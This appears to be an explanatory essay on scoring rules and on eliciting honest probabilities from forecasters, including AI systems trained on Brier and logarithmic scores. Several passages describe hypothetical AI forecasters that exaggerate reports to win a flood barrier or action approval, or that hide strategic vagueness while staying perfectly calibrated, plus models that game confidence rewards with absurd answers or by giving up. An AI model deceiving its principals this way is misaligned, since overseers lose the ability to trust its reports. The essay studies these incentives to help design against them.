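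The students could win $8, and their reports determined their chance of winning. A student who reported *r* won with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the urn was red and 1 − r² if it was blue. Economists call this method the binarized scoring rule. It turns the Brier score into a chance of winning a prize instead of an amount of money, so honesty is best even for people who dislike risk, as long as they want the highest chance of winning.

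All the students learned that an honest report would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the exact chance of winning that went with each report, and 41.5% of their reports differed from the probability they had been given. In a second group of 60, who did not see these chances, 21.7% of reports differed. When the given probability was not 50%, the first group moved their reports towards 50% in 28.3% of cases, and the second group did so in 5.8%. A third group did not see the chances at the start but learned them gradually from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

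The average false report in the fully informed group was off by 16.7 points, but these misreports cost students little. A student who was told 80% and reported 70% lowered their overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, an expected loss of 8 cents. The same misreport raised their chance of winning if the urn was blue from 36% to 51%. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because this gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was.

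Both groups faced the same flat score, but the uninformed group was more honest, so flatness alone does not explain the false reports. Another reason seems to have been that students wanted to insure themselves against the less likely colour, and a third was that they had difficulty combining the two chances. When a calculator combined them, false reports fell to 32.5%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The experimenters found no link between a student's attitude to risk and false reporting.

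Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the pull towards 50% by reanalysing the original data (*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*), so their result does not show that it would recur with other people. In a later review, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports (*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, 2024).

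### An AI that calculates its expected score exactly

An AI that calculated expected scores exactly and chose its reports only to maximise them would not behave like these students. It would combine the two chances correctly, and it would not insure against the less likely colour. It would reject any report that lowered its expected score, whether by 1 or by 0.0001. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect such an AI to shift its reports towards 50%, or to misreport at all.

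The penalty for a small misreport is still small here, because it depends only on the score. If an AI values anything besides its score, such as whether the barrier goes up, a misreport of five percentage points is worthwhile when the AI values its effect on that other thing at just over 0.0025 points of score.

Imprecise optimisation has a similar effect. Suppose an AI may settle on any report whose expected Brier score is within 0.01 of the best. It could then report any probability within ten percentage points of its belief, the same range the ministry's inspectors allowed. Keeping the report within one point would require an expected score within 0.0001 of the best, a hundred times closer. Two trained models could therefore have almost the same average score and still give probabilities several points apart on the question that decides whether the district gets its barrier.

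## What training an AI on a proper score achieves

Under a strictly proper score, each belief has a single report with the highest expected score, but training an AI on the score does not guarantee that the AI will give that report. Even if it does so during training, it may not be aiming for a high score. It may have learned a habit of weighing evidence, or it may have some other aim that accurate answers happened to serve. Which of these is true would matter for how it answers questions that nobody scores.

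### How a language model learns from settled questions

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events. One sample question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. The model had to forecast as of December 3, 2025, and received summaries of ten news articles published before then. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability. Training used only questions whose outcomes were already known, so the model's forecasts could not affect those outcomes. A separate system that never saw the forecasts had determined each outcome from later news.

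During training, the model answers each question eight times, and its reasoning and probability can differ between answers. Each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm subtracts the average of the eight scores. It then adjusts the model so that answers that scored above the average become more likely and the others less likely. Turtel and colleagues made 200 of these adjustments, each based on a batch of questions.

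In a simpler example, a model answers a question four times, with 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the evidence supports 30%. The table shows how far each answer's Brier score is above or below the average of the four.

| Report | If the event does not happen | If it happens | On average, at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |
| 30% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 40% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
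| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |

On any single question, the best score goes to an answer at one end of the range, either 20% or 50%. The answer that fits the evidence scores best only on average over many similar questions, and its advantage over answers ten points away is only 0.01. Training has to detect this small difference among much larger swings in the score, as does a principal trying to detect a small misreport.

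### Five strictly proper rules and five different forecasters

Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that OpenAI has released publicly, on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the score. The five scores, all strictly proper, were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores and two from the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). In terms of the earlier series of bets, Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near 50%. The researchers then tested the models on 965 questions kept out of training.

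The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, with the forecasts sorted into ten bins. The last three columns come from a statistical model that divides each improvement into bias, noise and information. Bias is a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low, noise is scatter unrelated to the outcomes, and information is variation that tracks them. The figures in these columns are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier penalty, and a negative figure means training made that part worse.

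| Score used in training | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Gain from less bias | Gain from less noise | Gain from more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

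Training clearly improved the forecasts. The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a penalty of 0.204. The untrained model's penalty was 0.018 lower than this, and the penalties of the best models after training were 0.039 lower. Much of the improvement came from reduced bias. The trained models stated low probabilities more often than the untrained one, which suggests that part of what they learned was that most such events do not happen.

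The five rules have the same best report for any evidence. If training had reached that report each time, the five models would have given the same probabilities, but their probabilities differed. The model trained on the logarithmic score gained more from reduced noise, and the one trained on the Brier score gained more from added information.

With one training run per rule, chance could explain some of these differences, so Turtel and colleagues ran the logarithmic and Brier training three times each. The Brier penalties ranged from 0.164 to 0.167 after logarithmic training and from 0.164 to 0.168 after Brier training. Either rule could therefore come out ahead depending on the run, but the difference in noise and information persisted.

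The experiment has other limits, so it is too early to conclude from it that any one rule is best for training forecasters. It covers one base model and one set of questions, and it uses the same training settings for every rule instead of the best settings for each. The models' average answer length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens (pieces of text), so some used far more computation per forecast than others. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software built the questions.

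### Adjustments that change the best answer

This experiment uses a variant of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. Standard GRPO also divides the results in each group of answers by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This would be harmless if the divisor were the same for every outcome, but in the example with four answers it is 0.079 if the event does not happen and 0.146 if it does. The division therefore gives the results almost twice as much weight when the event does not happen. On average, the 20% answer then beats the group by 0.42 and the 30% answer by only 0.29, and training pushes the model towards about 19%. Skill scores are improper for the same reason.

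In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a very simple model with the logarithmic score on artificial questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With the division, the model ended up stating the lowest available probability, 1%, for every category below 50%, and the highest, 99%, for every category above 50%. A forecaster scored by absolute error would do much the same. The model's calibration error was 0.24 with the division and less than 0.01 without it. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

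Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. With large groups, training pushes the model toward a distorted forecast, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the spread of the scores when that outcome occurs. This may sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability between outcomes. They also trained GLM-4.5-Air, another publicly released language model, with and without the division. With the division, its forecasts became steadily worse under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, but it still picked the right outcome about as often, so checking only its top answers would not have revealed the problem.

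Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason. They also left out a common penalty for departing from the original model. That penalty would make the best answer a compromise between the probability the evidence supports and the original model's forecast.

However, they did clip the reports, treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999. Clipping avoids numerical problems and stops the logarithmic score from falling to minus infinity, but it also gives reports of one in two thousand and one in a million the same score whatever happens. This matters for the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, since a guardrail against catastrophes might need a very low threshold. Suppose it blocked every action with more than a one in ten thousand chance of disaster. If a forecaster trained with this clipping considered an action less than 0.1% likely to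 cause disaster, it could report any probability below 0.1%, on either side of the threshold, and get the same score.

Another way of limiting the logarithmic score rewards a false report. Ye and colleagues consider a version that raises the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.001 if it is lower, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. A forecaster that puts the probability of a flood below about 0.27% then does best to report zero, because it earns the maximum score if there is no flood and the floor limits its loss if there is one. Ye and colleagues trained their main system on the Brier score, which needs no such floor.

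### Finding evidence and using it

Their system, AlphaBet, searches a dated news archive, chooses which articles to open, runs calculations and forecasts the same event on several dates before the event is settled. It can therefore fall short of the best forecast in two ways, which Ye and colleagues call the information gap and the reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the probability that the whole archive supports on a given date and the probability supported by the articles the system has read. The reporting gap is the difference between the probability those articles support and the one the system states. Ye and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper score, the expected losses from the two gaps add up to the whole average shortfall.

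They trained the system on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and tested it on 230 later ones. Its Brier penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Each figure is based on the sum of the squared gaps for all the options in a question, so these figures are not comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues.

To find out where the improvement came from, they gave the trained and untrained systems both sets of articles the two had found, without search tools. Reading the trained system's articles instead of the untrained system's lowered either system's penalty by about 0.015. Given the same articles, the trained system's penalty was 0.058 to 0.060 lower than the untrained system's, and it was still 0.035 lower when neither had any articles. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities.

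The score compares the system's reports with outcomes, not with its beliefs, so a better score after training does not show that the system became more honest. Suppose the articles support 46% and the system reports 52%. It may have misread the articles and believe 52%, or it may believe 46% and misstate it. The gap is six points in both cases, and the score is the same. Training can improve the belief, the report or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

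### Confidence in its own answers

Researchers have also trained language models to state how confident they are in their own answers. Developers usually reward a model for correct answers and give it nothing for wrong ones, which encourages confident guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) instead gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence in each answer, right or wrong. On questions that require combining several passages of text, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the usual reward, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

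The benefit was smaller outside the training material. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on the proper score had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the usual reward and 0.40 for the untrained model. It was also still overconfident on these questions, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

The point for a correct answer is essential because the model chooses which answer it rates. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, a model that honestly reports *p* as its confidence has an expected Brier score of −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when *p* is either 1 or 0. A model rewarded only by the Brier score can therefore get the maximum score by giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence in it. With the extra point, the expected reward becomes p², so the model does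 best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed that training can lead to the absurd solution. When they trained a small language model on the Brier or the logarithmic score alone, it answered at most about three questions in ten thousand correctly.

They also tested a subtler flaw. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the model does better to give up on any question it would probably get wrong. On the hardest of the questions that require combining passages, accuracy fell from 21% to 10%. On one set of maths problems it fell to almost zero, but on another the accuracy on hard problems hardly changed, from 32.3% to 31.9%. The incentive was the same in all three cases,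 but the model learned to follow it to very different degrees. Here the principal benefits if the model doesn't learn the best-scoring behaviour, but a principal who relies on honesty being the best-scoring behaviour can't be sure the model will learn it either.

Later work has kept the Brier score but varied what the model rates. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence the model states in its reasoning.

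### Equal scores and different answers

A model trained very close to the best average score can still be far off on a particular question. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced the term predictive multiplicity for prediction problems in which models of similar quality give conflicting answers. It considered yes-or-no predictions, and Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun extended the idea to probabilities in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022). In one of their examples, two models fitted to 400 cases have average logarithmic scores of −0.41 and −0.42 and make the same yes-or-no predictions, but for one case the first model gives a risk of 9.3% and the second gives 40.0%.

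This is possible because an average score gives each case little weight. The models that Turtel and colleagues trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores differed by only 0.0005 in average Brier penalty, or about 0.48 in total over 965 questions. A forecaster that accepted an expected loss of this size could misreport its probability on one question by 69 percentage points, or on five questions by 31 points each, and report honestly on the rest. A longer test would give each question even less weight.

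A model can also give different answers to the same question. Turtel and colleagues sampled five answers to each test question. For the model trained on the Brier score, the average penalty was 0.165 for individual answers and 0.161 for the median of the five. This difference would arise if the five answers typically scattered by about six percentage points around their middle. The ministry could therefore get a different decision on its flood barrier by asking the same model twice. Taking the median reduces this scatter but does not remove an error that all five answers share.

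There is no sign that the disagreements in these experiments served any purpose, but the average score would allow deliberate ones to the same extent.

### Questions that nobody will settle

Turtel and colleagues trained only on questions that could be settled unambiguously, with forecasts looking 7 to 90 days ahead. Principals will also want answers about events decades away or about actions that nobody ends up taking. If a guardrail blocks an action because the forecaster predicts harm, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmful. No outcome can correct such a forecast, so the principal has to trust that what the forecaster learned from settled questions carries over. Damani and colleagues found that calibration dropped on unfamiliar questions, which is a reason for caution, and they could measure the drop only because those questions had known answers.

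Whether the forecaster also gives good answers to questions that won't be scored depends on why it gave good answers in training. Three kinds of forecaster could have identical training records. One that learned a habit of weighing evidence may apply the habit to every question. One that has an outside interest and knows that nobody will check its answer can give whatever answer serves that interest. One that pursues its score is the kind the theorem describes, but it has no reason to prefer one report to another on a question that will never be scored.

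A forecaster that tries to maximize its score still has a reason to be honest if it thinks somebody might settle the question. But its expected loss from a misreport is proportional to the chance of that happening. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is a hundredth of what it would be for the same misreport on a question that is certain to be settled.

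## Forecasters that gain from the decision their report triggers

A division head who forecasts demand for a new product may want her company to develop it, because the project would enlarge her budget. The company can score her forecast with a strictly proper rule, but the forecast also influences the company's decision. An AI that cares about a decision its forecast influences likewise has a reason to misreport, even when someone is certain to check the forecast against the outcome.

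### An interest that grows with the report

Suppose a forecaster gives its Brier score a weight of *b* and also gains *g* times its report, because a higher number wins it something. Leaving out a term that the report does not affect, it expects

gr − b(r − p)².

As the forecaster raises its report, it gains at a rate of g and loses at a rate of 2b(r − p). The loss rate is zero at the honest report, so a small exaggeration always pays. The two rates are equal at

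r = p + g/(2b).

If *g* is one tenth of *b*, every report moves up by five percentage points, to a maximum of 100%. A forecaster that believes the probability is 70% reports 75%, and one that believes it is 95% or more reports 100%.

The shift is proportional to the interest because the forecaster's expected score falls at a rate proportional to the distance between its report and its belief. A forecaster with twice the interest therefore shifts its report twice as far. The score it loses is proportional to the square of the shift. With *b* at 1 and *g* at 0.1, it loses 0.0025 points of score and gains 0.005 from the higher report. With *g* at 0.01, it still shifts its report by half a percentage point, but loses only 0.000025 points of score.

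For other smooth scores, Lovén and Tarkoma show that a small interest moves the report by roughly *g*/*b* divided by the curvature at the belief. With the logarithmic score and *g* at one tenth of *b*, the report moves by about 2.5 percentage points at a belief of 50% and by less than one at 90%.

A principal who knew *g* and *b* could subtract five points from every Brier-scored report below 100% and recover the belief. But the principal usually does not know *g*. An expert may hide her interest, and an AI may have acquired one by accident in training. The principal could estimate a constant shift from a few hundred settled questions, but not if the forecaster cares about only one decision in a hundred.

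### Paying a larger score

Doubling *b* halves the shift. If *g* is at most 0.1, setting *b* to 5 keeps every report within one percentage point of the belief. Raising *b* is therefore enough when the principal can put an upper limit on *g*, tolerate a small error and afford the payments. It would not work on the worst-case oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which values its own release above everything else. The principal also may not control *b* when the forecaster is an AI, because a larger reward in training need not make the trained system put more weight on its score.

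This remedy requires a larger increase in the score when the decision has a threshold. The ministry's AI gains nothing by moving its report from 30% to 35%, but it gets the whole barrier by crossing 50%. If the barrier is worth *g* to the AI, it will exaggerate by up to √(g/b) to get it. If *g* is 0.04 and *b* is 1, that is 20 percentage points, so the AI reports just over 50% for any belief between 30% and 50%. Halving this range requires making the score four times as large.

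Users can also protect themselves by relying less on the forecasts. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) model a platform that supplies forecasts to a customer and bears a cost when they differ from the truth. When that cost is low, the customer responds less to the forecasts and so gets less use out of them.

### A payment that cancels the interest

Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes cancelling the expert's interest in the decision instead of outweighing it. The principal pays a strictly proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to the expert. The ministry would give its AI the Brier score, minus 0.04 if the barrier goes up. The AI values the barrier at 0.04, so the two amounts cancel and only the Brier score still depends on its report. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for an interested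 expert is a proper score minus the decision's value to that expert.

The deduction can also vary with the outcome. A division head might gain influence if the company develops the product and it sells, but lose influence if the product fails. The expert does not need to know the principal's threshold, because the principal can publish the score and promise to deduct the value to the expert of whatever decision it later makes. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction would weaken the incentive to misreport but not remove it, since the expert can guess roughly where the threshold lies.

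An expert who has to pay for the decisions she wants may prefer not to forecast, especially if she thinks the company will develop the product anyway. To ensure that she forecasts whatever she expects, the principal must leave her at least as well off as she would be under her favourite decision. This can cost the principal as much as the largest difference in value to the expert between any two decisions. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who want roughly what the principal wants, who have little at stake, or whom the principal can oblige to answer. An AI system presumably belongs to the last group.

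The principal can make the expert exactly honest only by knowing what each decision is worth to the expert. If the ministry deducts 0.04 but the AI values the barrier at 0.05, the AI keeps an interest of 0.01 and will still exaggerate by up to ten points. If the AI values the barrier at only 0.03, the deduction is too large, and the AI will understate its belief by up to ten points to keep the barrier down.

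Boutilier shows that such mistakes do limited damage, because a small misreport changes the decision only near the threshold, where the principal has little to lose. In the flood example, a ten-point misreport costs the ministry at most about 1 million euros on average. He also suggests giving the score more curvature around the threshold. The score described earlier, with a curvature of 11 between 45% and 55%, would reduce the largest misreport that benefits the forecaster from ten points to about four.

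### When the interest is private

In the working paper *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, Cowgill (2026) proves that no payment can restore exact honesty without this knowledge if the principal asks only for a probability. Suppose the AI might value the barrier at either 0.03 or 0.05, whatever it believes about the flood. If a payment makes honesty optimal in both cases, the decision cannot depend on the report.

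In the flood example, a deduction of 0.03 still lets an AI with the larger interest gain 0.02 from the barrier, while a deduction of 0.05 gives an AI with the smaller interest a reason to avoid the barrier. Cowgill's proof covers every payment that depends on the report and the outcome, and it holds however close the two possible interests are. The principal can still reward accuracy, but only if it makes the decision without the forecast.

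Cowgill's solution is to ask forecasters how much they value the decision as well as what they believe. In his example, a manufacturer gains 1 from expanding its capacity if demand is high and loses 1 if demand is low. A manager values the expansion at an amount between 0 and 1 that only she knows. The firm expands if her stated probability of high demand and her stated value add up to at least 1, and she pays the firm 1 if it expands and demand is low. If she believes the probability is 70% and values the expansion at 0.4, she expects to pay 0.3, so she wants the expansion and gets it by answering honestly. If she values it at only 0.2, she doesn't want it because she would expect to pay more than it is worth to her, and she prevents it by answering honestly.

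This solution would suit an AI guardrail badly. At a belief of 30% and a value of 0.8, the firm expands even though it expects to lose 0.4, because it expects the manager to pay it 0.7. A principal trying to prevent disasters does not want to sell approvals. Honesty is also only one of many best answers, as Cowgill points out, because all answers that lead to the same decision lead to the same payments. A manager who believes 70% could report 99% without losing anything, which is the kind of freedom that strictly proper scoring was meant to remove.

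### Raising the bar for approval

In a preprint, Lovén and Tarkoma consider a principal who cannot change the payments. An AI agent proposes an action and reports the probability that it will succeed. The AI receives a strictly proper score for the report and also values permission to act. Training has already fixed the scoring rule, and the AI has no money to pay for approvals, so the principal can choose only how approval depends on the report.

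The principal wants to approve an action only if its chance of success is above a break-even point. If approval ignored the report, the AI would stay honest, but the principal couldn't use the report to decide. If the chance of approval instead rose linearly with the report, then under the Brier score all reports would shift by the same amount, except those that reach 100%, so the principal could still work out the AI's beliefs. But the principal would also approve some bad actions and refuse some good ones. The best approval rule sorts actions correctly, so it has to go from certain refusal to certain approval as the report rises. An AI whose honest report would fall just short of approval then does better by exaggerating.

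Boutilier and others had already shown that a proper score no longer ensures honest reports when the forecaster has an interest in the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma add that the principal creates this conflict by choosing the best approval rule, and that the principal can allow for the resulting exaggeration.

Suppose the break-even point is 60%, the AI receives the Brier score, and approval is worth 0.04 points to it. If the principal approves every report of at least 60%, the AI will report at least 60% whenever it believes the probability is above 40%. If the AI's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the wrong approvals reduce the principal's expected gain over refusing everything by a quarter, compared with approving only when the AI's belief is at least 60%.

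The principal can avoid this loss by raising the approval threshold to 80%. An AI that believes 60% would lose 0.2², or 0.04, by reporting 80%, which equals its gain from approval. An AI that believes less than 60% would lose more by reporting 80% than it would gain from approval.

| Belief | Cost of reporting 80% | Best report | Principal's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0900 | 50% | refuse |
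| 55% | 0.0625 | 55% | refuse |
| 65% | 0.0225 | 80% | approve |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 80% | approve |
| 90% | 0.0100 | 90% | approve |

Every AI with a belief between 60% and 80% reports 80%, and all others report honestly. The principal approves the same actions it would have approved if it had known their beliefs.

The same method works for every strictly proper score, as long as the AI does not value approval too much. The principal sets the bar so that an AI whose belief is at the break-even point would lose exactly as much expected score by reporting the bar as it would gain from approval. Under the Brier score, the bar is the break-even point plus the square root of the value of approval. Under the logarithmic score, the same break-even point and value of approval put the bar at about 73%. The principal does not need to know how common each belief is to set the bar.

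The bar can also be gradual rather than a sudden cut-off. In the Brier example, the chance of approval could rise steadily from zero at 70% to certainty at 80%, and the principal would make the same decisions. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule that sorts the actions perfectly must be at least this steep at its steepest point.

This incentive can affect an AI that does not reason about approval. In a companion preprint, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain assumptions about how a model's reports vary, training on the Brier score plus a reward for approval pushes the model away from honest reports. They also tested their predictions by generating several answers from openly available language models and selecting the one with the highest combined reward. They report that the experiment confirmed all five predictions, including exaggeration,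 and that the results held in two further model families. The results show which answers such a reward favours, but they do not show that the models wanted approval, because the selection itself favoured answers that won it.

### Right decisions and false numbers

To set the bar correctly, the principal has to know what approval is worth to the AI relative to its score. If the prize is 0.09, a bar at 80% lets through actions with as little as a 50% chance of success. If it is 0.01, the same bar makes the principal refuse good actions with a 60% to 70% chance of success. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that they assume this knowledge, and it may be as hard to obtain as the knowledge that Boutilier's deduction requires.

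The prize for approval must also not be too large. Under the Brier score, exaggerating from 60% to 100% worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.16. If approval is worth more than that, some bad actions get through even when the principal requires a report of 100%. The principal can then approve only some of the reports at 100%. With a prize of 0.32, approving half of them keeps the bad actions out, but the principal also refuses half of the good ones. The logarithmic score puts no limit on the prize, because a false report of 100% carries an infinite expected penalty, though clipping the reports during training would bring the limit back.

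Lovén and Tarkoma derive the bar for a single decision about an action that either succeeds or fails. They assume that the AI receives a score for its report even if the principal refuses the action, although nobody may ever learn whether a refused action would have worked. Suppose the AI instead gets a Brier score of zero, the best possible, whenever the principal refuses. An AI that believes the action has a 90% chance of success would then prefer a refusal, because it expects a penalty of 0.09 for an honest report and values approval at only 0.04. Scoring only the actions taken can therefore give even a forecaster with no outside interest a reason to influence the decision. The same problem arises with competing forecasters.

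Even when all these conditions hold, the reports are still false, because a report of 80% may stand for any belief between 60% and 80%. This doesn't affect a principal who uses the number only to approve or refuse, but it matters to anyone else who relies on it. If beliefs are spread evenly across that range, the actions reported at 80% succeed only about 70% of the time, so an insurer who priced them at a 20% risk of failure would lose money. Lovén and Tarkoma mention clinicians who read a triage score, and averages of several forecasts, where a shared exaggeration does not cancel out. If the principal could deduct 0.04 from the AI's score for every approval, as Boutilier's method would, the reports would become honest, but the principal's decisions would be no better.

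The AI in this example has a single best report for every belief except 60%, where it is indifferent between reporting 60% and 80%. A forecaster with a unique best report can still be dishonest, because an outside interest can change which report is best.

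## Why calibration cannot show that a forecaster is honest or informative

A principal who can't tell from the score whether a forecaster is honest can't establish its honesty by checking its calibration either. When a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecaster said 70%, so people can take its probabilities at face value. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while withholding much of what it knows, and it can even achieve calibration without knowing anything about the weather.

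### Comparing reports with frequencies

To measure calibration, the principal groups the forecasts by report and checks how often the event happened in each group. Suppose a forecaster said 70% on 60 days, of which 45 were rainy, and 20% on 40 days, of which 12 were rainy. The frequencies are 75% and 30%, so the gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

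Σ (n_r / n) × |f_r − r|,

where n is the number of forecasts, n_r is the number that stated the probability *r*, and f_r is the frequency of the event among those. In this case it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

Chance alone produces some calibration error, even when a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. If the true chance of rain is 50% on each of 100 days and the forecaster reports 50% each time, the number of rainy days will typically miss 50 by about four, giving a measured calibration error of about 0.04.

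Grouping also gives misleading results when the reports are very precise. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster that states each probability exactly almost never repeats a number, so each group contains one forecast and its frequency is either 0 or 1. The measured error is at least one third, however many forecasts there are, while a forecaster that always says 50% has an error close to zero.

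Practitioners therefore group neighbouring reports into bins. Researchers who measured the calibration of trained language models, for example, used ten bins. But errors within a bin can cancel. If a forecaster says 71% whenever the chance is 79%, and equally often says 79% when the chance is 71%, the bin from 70% to 80% shows no error.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose that half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance. An informed forecaster knows which days are which and says 90% or 10% accordingly. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 90% of the days given a 90% forecast and on 10% of the days given a 10% forecast. A forecaster who says 50% every day is also perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of all days.

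However, the informed forecaster is far more useful. Its average Brier penalty is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the other forecaster. Foster and Hart (2023) give a more extreme example, in which it rains every second day. A forecaster that says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days has a penalty of zero, while one that always says 50% has a penalty of 0.25. Both have a calibration error of zero.

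An informed forecaster can also stay calibrated while being vague only on days it chooses. Suppose a city cancels outdoor events if the forecast chance of rain is above 80%, and an AI forecaster is trying to keep certain events from being cancelled. Over 1,000 days, it picks ten days with a 90% chance of rain and forecasts 50%, so the city does not cancel. To cover this up, it also forecasts 50% on ten days with a 10% chance, when the city would not have cancelled anyway. On average, it will rain on nine of the first ten days and one of the other ten, which is half of the twenty. The forecaster's calibration stays perfect, apart from chance variation, even though it has changed the city's decision on ten days.

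The vagueness raises the average penalty only slightly. On each of the twenty days the expected penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.09. These days are 2% of the total, so the average penalty rises by 0.02 × 0.16, or 0.0032, from 0.09 to 0.0932. Over the 1,000 days the total penalty rises by 3.2, but an honest forecaster's total has a standard deviation of about 7.6 from chance alone. Even a principal who knew that an honest forecaster would average 0.09 could not tell from this total that anything was wrong.

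A forecaster can merge any groups of days in the same way and stay calibrated, as long as it reports their average probability. The added Brier penalty is the variance of the merged beliefs, multiplied by the share of days involved. Merging equal numbers of days with chances of 68% and 72% adds only 0.0004 to the penalty per merged day. If a decision depends on a threshold of 70%, this merging hides which days are above it.

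### How the Brier penalty divides

The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the average Brier penalty into three parts. If the forecasts are grouped by report, and f is the frequency of the event over all forecasts, the penalty equals

Σ (n_r / n)(r − f_r)² − Σ (n_r / n)(f_r − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first sum measures miscalibration, this time with squared gaps. The second sum measures informativeness, which is how far the group frequencies lie from the overall frequency. It has a minus sign because informativeness lowers the penalty. The last term is the inherent uncertainty of the events, which the forecaster can't affect unless its reports influence the events. It is also the penalty for stating the overall frequency every time.

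In the rain example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The table includes a fourth forecaster that can tell the two kinds of day apart but forecasts 80% and 20% instead of 90% and 10%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Inherent uncertainty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.25 | 0.0900 |
| Says 50% on 2% of days, otherwise 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.1568 | 0.25 | 0.0932 |
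| Says 80% or 20% | 0.01 | 0.1600 | 0.25 | 0.1000 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |

The forecaster that says 80% or 20% is the only miscalibrated one, yet it is much more useful than the one that always says 50%. After enough days, the principal can see that its 80% forecasts mean a 90% chance and correct for it, but no correction can distinguish wet days from dry ones when the forecast is always 50%. A principal who chose between these two by calibration alone would choose the less useful one.

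A proper score discourages vagueness, because a vaguer forecast is less informative and receives a larger penalty. But a forecaster that honestly could not predict the weather on those twenty days would have the same record as the AI that wanted the events to go ahead. The principal would need to know how informative the AI could have been to conclude that it had withheld something, and principals usually consult a forecaster because they lack this knowledge.

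### Why forecasters expect to be calibrated

Calibration is also weak evidence that a forecaster has a good model of the world. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid considered a forecaster that starts with a probability for every possible sequence of events and updates by the rules of probability as it learns each outcome. He proved that such a forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

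The proof uses the difference between each outcome and the forecaster's report. The forecaster expects this difference to be zero on average, given what it knows when it reports. The same is true for any set of days the forecaster could select in advance, such as all the days on which it says 70%. A version of the law of large numbers then implies that the average difference on those days shrinks to zero, with probability one according to the forecaster.

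The proof does not assume that the forecaster's probabilities are right, so a forecaster with a bad model of the weather is as certain of its future calibration as one with a good model. It may turn out to be miscalibrated, but only if it keeps forecasting from its model. A forecaster that cares more about passing the test can instead use its past errors to choose its next report.

### Passing the test without any knowledge

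*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example. Suppose the principal checks only whether the average report ends up close to the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster that knows nothing can report 100% when its past reports have been too low on average, 0% when they have been too high, and 50% when they match. Each report of 100% or 0% either reduces the accumulated error or leaves it unchanged, so the average error shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the weather.

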